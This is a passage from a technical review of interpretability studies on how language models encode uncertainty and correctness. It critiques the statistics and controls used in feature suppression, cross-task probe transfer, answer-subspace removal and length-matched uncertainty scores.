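The random features are a useful null because they passed the same screen and had almost no effect. Gemma's results had the same pattern but were weaker. Suppressing 39 confounded features produced a gain of 0.20 points, or 14 of about 7,021 questions. If more than about 50 answers switched between right and wrong, a net gain of 14 is within two standard errors of zero. Llama's gain of about 77 questions is much harder to attribute to chance.

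Patel and colleagues describe the confounded features as harmful to output quality, but that depends heavily on the criterion used to select them. When they selected features only for lowering entropy, 86 of the 102 qualified, and suppressing those 86 cut accuracy by 10.78 points.

Even with the full screen, Llama is overconfident after suppression, with an average entropy of 0.205 nats. A model that is right 63 percent of the time and gives accurate probabilities must have an average entropy of at least 0.51 nats, which it reaches if it is certain about 26 percent of the questions and evenly split between two options on the rest. Much of the uncertainty these features carried was therefore justified.

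Suppressing pure uncertainty features without the screen could reduce accuracy substantially. Suppressing one feature in layer 31, the last of Llama's 32 layers if they are numbered from zero, lowered accuracy by 10.21 points. Features this close to the output help set the token scores directly, so suppressing one can easily change the answer as well as the confidence.

The experiment's best evidence for separation is that intervening on a small set of features can greatly change Llama's confidence while barely changing its accuracy. But accuracy can stay constant even when answers change, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Counting how often the favoured option changed would test more directly whether the intervention changed the estimate.

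The confounded features also predicted whether an answer was correct. Three of them, from the middle of Llama, reached an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.805 for the model's output entropy. Pure incorrectness features stayed near chance. The simplest explanation is that the three features encode an early version of the model's uncertainty, which predicts errors because uncertain answers are more often wrong.

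### Correctness probes on new tasks

If a probe for correctness detects something general about a model's reliability, it should work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues tested this in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), using seven datasets of trivia, reading comprehension, biology and maths questions. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression probe on a language model's activity at the end of its answers. They then tested every probe on every dataset and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of probes' weight vectors. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 3,584 dimensions.

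Probes transferred well among some of the trivia datasets and poorly between most other pairs. Azizian and colleagues describe most pairs of probes as near-orthogonal, which they define as a cosine below 0.5. This definition is generous, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and is 30 standard deviations above chance for random directions in 3,584 dimensions. Real activity fills fewer dimensions, so the appropriate null would be wider, but the paper reports no null for the cosines. It also reports no noise ceiling, so we can't tell how much of each angle is due to estimation error. The cosines also compare probe weights, not coding directions, and the weights may differ because each task has its own distracting variation to cancel.

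Sampling noise probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Azizian and colleagues compared each transferred probe with one trained on the test dataset, which is the right benchmark, and many transferred probes did much worse. For each dataset, they also built the best weighted sum of the six probes from the other datasets. If all seven true directions were the same and the probes differed only by noise, combining six would average out much of that noise. If each probe had a reliability of 0.3, the average of six would have a reliability of 0.72 and should beat the dataset's own probe. The combined probes did worse than the datasets' own probes, so the best readout does seem to differ between tasks.

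Azizian and colleagues also found that adding the weights of all seven probes gave about the same performance as training one probe on all the data. This result is compatible with anything from orthogonal to identical directions, although they take it as evidence of orthogonality, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere with each other. Interference requires weights that oppose each other. If the seven probes were identical, adding them would only multiply the weights by seven and leave every AUC unchanged.

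Cosines predicted transfer, with a correlation of 0.59 between the cosine of two probes and how well one worked on the other's dataset. The reported p-value, 0.000038, is what 42 independent train–test pairs would give, but these pairs all involve the same seven probes, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. A fairer test would repeatedly shuffle the dataset names in the table of cosines and recompute the correlation each time.

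### Changes in answer format

A maths answer and a trivia answer differ in much more than topic. They can have different lengths and different kinds of tokens at the end, where researchers usually record the activity. Srey and colleagues separated some of these effects by sorting their seven datasets into three formats: short answers, yes/no questions and multiple choice. For Qwen-3-8B, these are the average AUCs for predicting correctness on a new dataset:

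| Input to the linear probe | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activity at the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Activity averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Three summary numbers | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Sampling noise can't account for the drop in AUC from 0.79 to 0.60. Srey and colleagues held out about 200 of the roughly 1,000 questions in each dataset for testing. If 60 of those 200 answers are wrong, an AUC near chance has a standard error of about 0.045, and each figure in the table averages many train–test pairs. But they ran the transfer tests with only one random seed, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

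A uniform shift in activity between formats wouldn't change the ranking within a dataset, so the drop means that the signal for correctness along the old probe's weights is weaker, noisier or in a different direction. The format may not be the only cause, because the yes/no questions also differ from the short-answer ones in content, and some come with a passage. Asking the same questions in several formats would separate the effect of format from these other differences.

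The last row of the table matters most for claims about task-specific codes. Two of its three summary numbers measure how much the activity varies from layer to layer, and the third is the entropy of the output. A probe on these three numbers lost hardly any accuracy when the format changed, while a probe on thousands of activity values lost most of its advantage over chance. A linear probe may therefore transfer poorly only because it learned a format-specific shortcut when a more general readout was available, so poor transfer doesn't show that the model lacks a general signal of uncertainty. This result may not hold across models, because the ranking of the inputs changed substantially in Gemma-3-12B.

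Some of these numbers transferred unreliably when used alone. A linear probe with a single input can learn only a threshold and whether high values mean right or wrong. A probe on entropy alone had an average AUC on new datasets of 0.39 within a format and 0.42 between formats. These scores are below 0.5 because the sign learned on one dataset was often wrong for another. A change of direction in activity space cannot explain this, because the probe's only input is one number. Srey and colleagues found similar reversals for the two measures of variation between layers and attribute them to unstable fitting.

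They also took probes trained on all seven datasets and tested them on single claims from longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. Performance was modest and varied with the model and the subject, though some of that variation may be noise. For example, only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books are labeled wrong, so any AUC between 0.39 and 0.61 is compatible with chance. The real uncertainty is larger because claims from the same text aren't independent.

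Both transfer studies try to predict correctness across different tasks. They give good evidence that a monitor trained on one kind of question may fail on another, but neither tests whether uncertainty is encoded along the same direction when the answer changes within a single task.

### Removing the answer first

Another way to separate two signals is to remove one from the activity and look for the other in what remains. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, did this with three "omni" models, which accept sound and images as well as text. They gave each model the same four-option question once with a sound and once with an equivalent image. They then removed the model's answer from its activity and tested whether the remaining activity could predict if the two answers would differ. Such disagreement is at best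 a rough proxy for uncertainty, but the removed answer is the model's estimate in the strict sense.

1. Train a linear probe to read which option the model chose from its activity at the point where it answers. The probe has four weight vectors, one for each option. Adding the same vector to all four changes nothing, so only three dimensions matter, and these form the *answer subspace*.
2. Subtract from each activity vector its projection onto the answer subspace.
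3. Join the remainders from the sound and image versions, along with their difference, and train a second probe to predict disagreement.

Cho and Park tested the models on two families of questions. In all six combinations of model and question family, the remainder predicted disagreement better than the answer subspace did, by 0.04 to 0.23 in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes). It also predicted disagreement better than random subspaces of matched size. Cho and Park conclude that information about disagreement lies mainly outside the answer subspace.

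This is only true for linear probes. In the last layer, each answer can be decoded from the answer subspace with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.997, so decoding both answers and comparing them would detect disagreement in roughly 87 to 99 percent of cases. A linear probe can't make this comparison, for the same reason that it can't decode the mixed dichotomy in an additive code. The second probe must have found something else, such as signs that a question is difficult, but it missed most of the information about disagreement.

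Removing the direction of a probe's weights from the activity also may not remove the variable. In the earlier two-unit code, each degree of the estimate moves the activity by (1, 0) and each degree of spread moves it by (1, 1). The estimate probe that ignores spread has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, 0.5), so the estimate still affects the activity, but now along the same line as the uncertainty, and no probe can tell them apart. Removing the coding direction (1, 0) instead would eliminate the estimate and leave (0, 1) for the uncertainty. Whichever subspace researchers remove, they should check that a new answer probe trained on the remaining activity performs at chance before they interpret a second signal.

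One control in the study may be vulnerable to such leftovers. To check that the disagreement signal wasn't just the answer, Cho and Park restricted the analysis to questions with the same answer to the sound version. They could still decode disagreement at least as well as before, and better than a null with shuffled labels. But if the answer to the sound is always A, disagreement means that the answer to the image is not A, which a linear probe can read from any trace of that answer in the remainder. A stronger control would hold both answers fixed, but that would also fix whether they agree, leaving no variation to decode. Uncertainty doesn't have this problem, since entropy can vary while the favoured option stays the same.

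The interventions are more convincing. Pushing the activity along the answer subspace changed many of the models' answers. An equally large push along the two main disagreement directions had almost no effect, as did a push along random directions. When Cho and Park pushed the answer subspace for only one version of a question, the two answers tended to diverge. When they pushed it for both versions, the answers mostly still agreed. The disagreement directions therefore predict behaviour but don't affect it nearly as much as the answer subspace does. The subtraction in the second step guarantees the right angle between the two subspaces, so that angle isn't a finding.

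### Matching answers for length

Long answers are more often wrong, so an uncertainty score may be measuring length. A *length-matched* comparison controls for this by comparing right and wrong answers of about the same length. A score that depends only on length then has an AUC of about 0.5.

If researchers sort the answers into bins by length, the bins have to be narrow, since lengths would still vary widely within a bin of 1,000 to 5,000 words. Matching can also remove real information about uncertainty, because a difficult problem may make a model both less certain and more likely to write a long answer. The unmatched score is the relevant one for a user who only wants to catch errors. The matched score is a better test of whether a method measures anything besides length.

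Braun and colleagues tested U-Space on three reasoning models and four benchmarks, where it beat established alternatives both with and without control for length. This supports the claim that it detects more than long answers. The U-Space score is the product of two quantities. The first is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the model's reasoning. The second measures how the activity at the end of the reasoning aligns with four uncertainty directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. Because the score combines both, its success alone doesn't show how much the directions contribute.

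The alignment measure also does not depend on the strength of the signal. It rescales the four projections to a fixed overall length and then applies a function that favours positive values. Equal positive projections on all four directions give the maximum of about 2.63, and equal negative ones give the minimum of about 0.63. Activity that barely enters the four-dimensional space can therefore score as high as activity that lies mostly inside it. If a model encodes greater uncertainty by moving its activity further along the same direction, the score will not change.

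Unlike trained probes, U-Space takes its directions from the vocabulary rather than from labelled answers, so they can't pick up a correlation between estimate and uncertainty in a training set. But the words themselves may carry information about the estimate. When Braun and colleagues looked for a direction for missing information by contrasting prompts, it promoted words such as "cannot" and "unable". A model that is certain that penguins cannot fly might activate a similar direction. Length matching wouldn't reveal this, because "yes" and "no" are equally short. Comparing confident "yes" answers with confident "no" answers would show whether the score stays the same when only the estimate changes.
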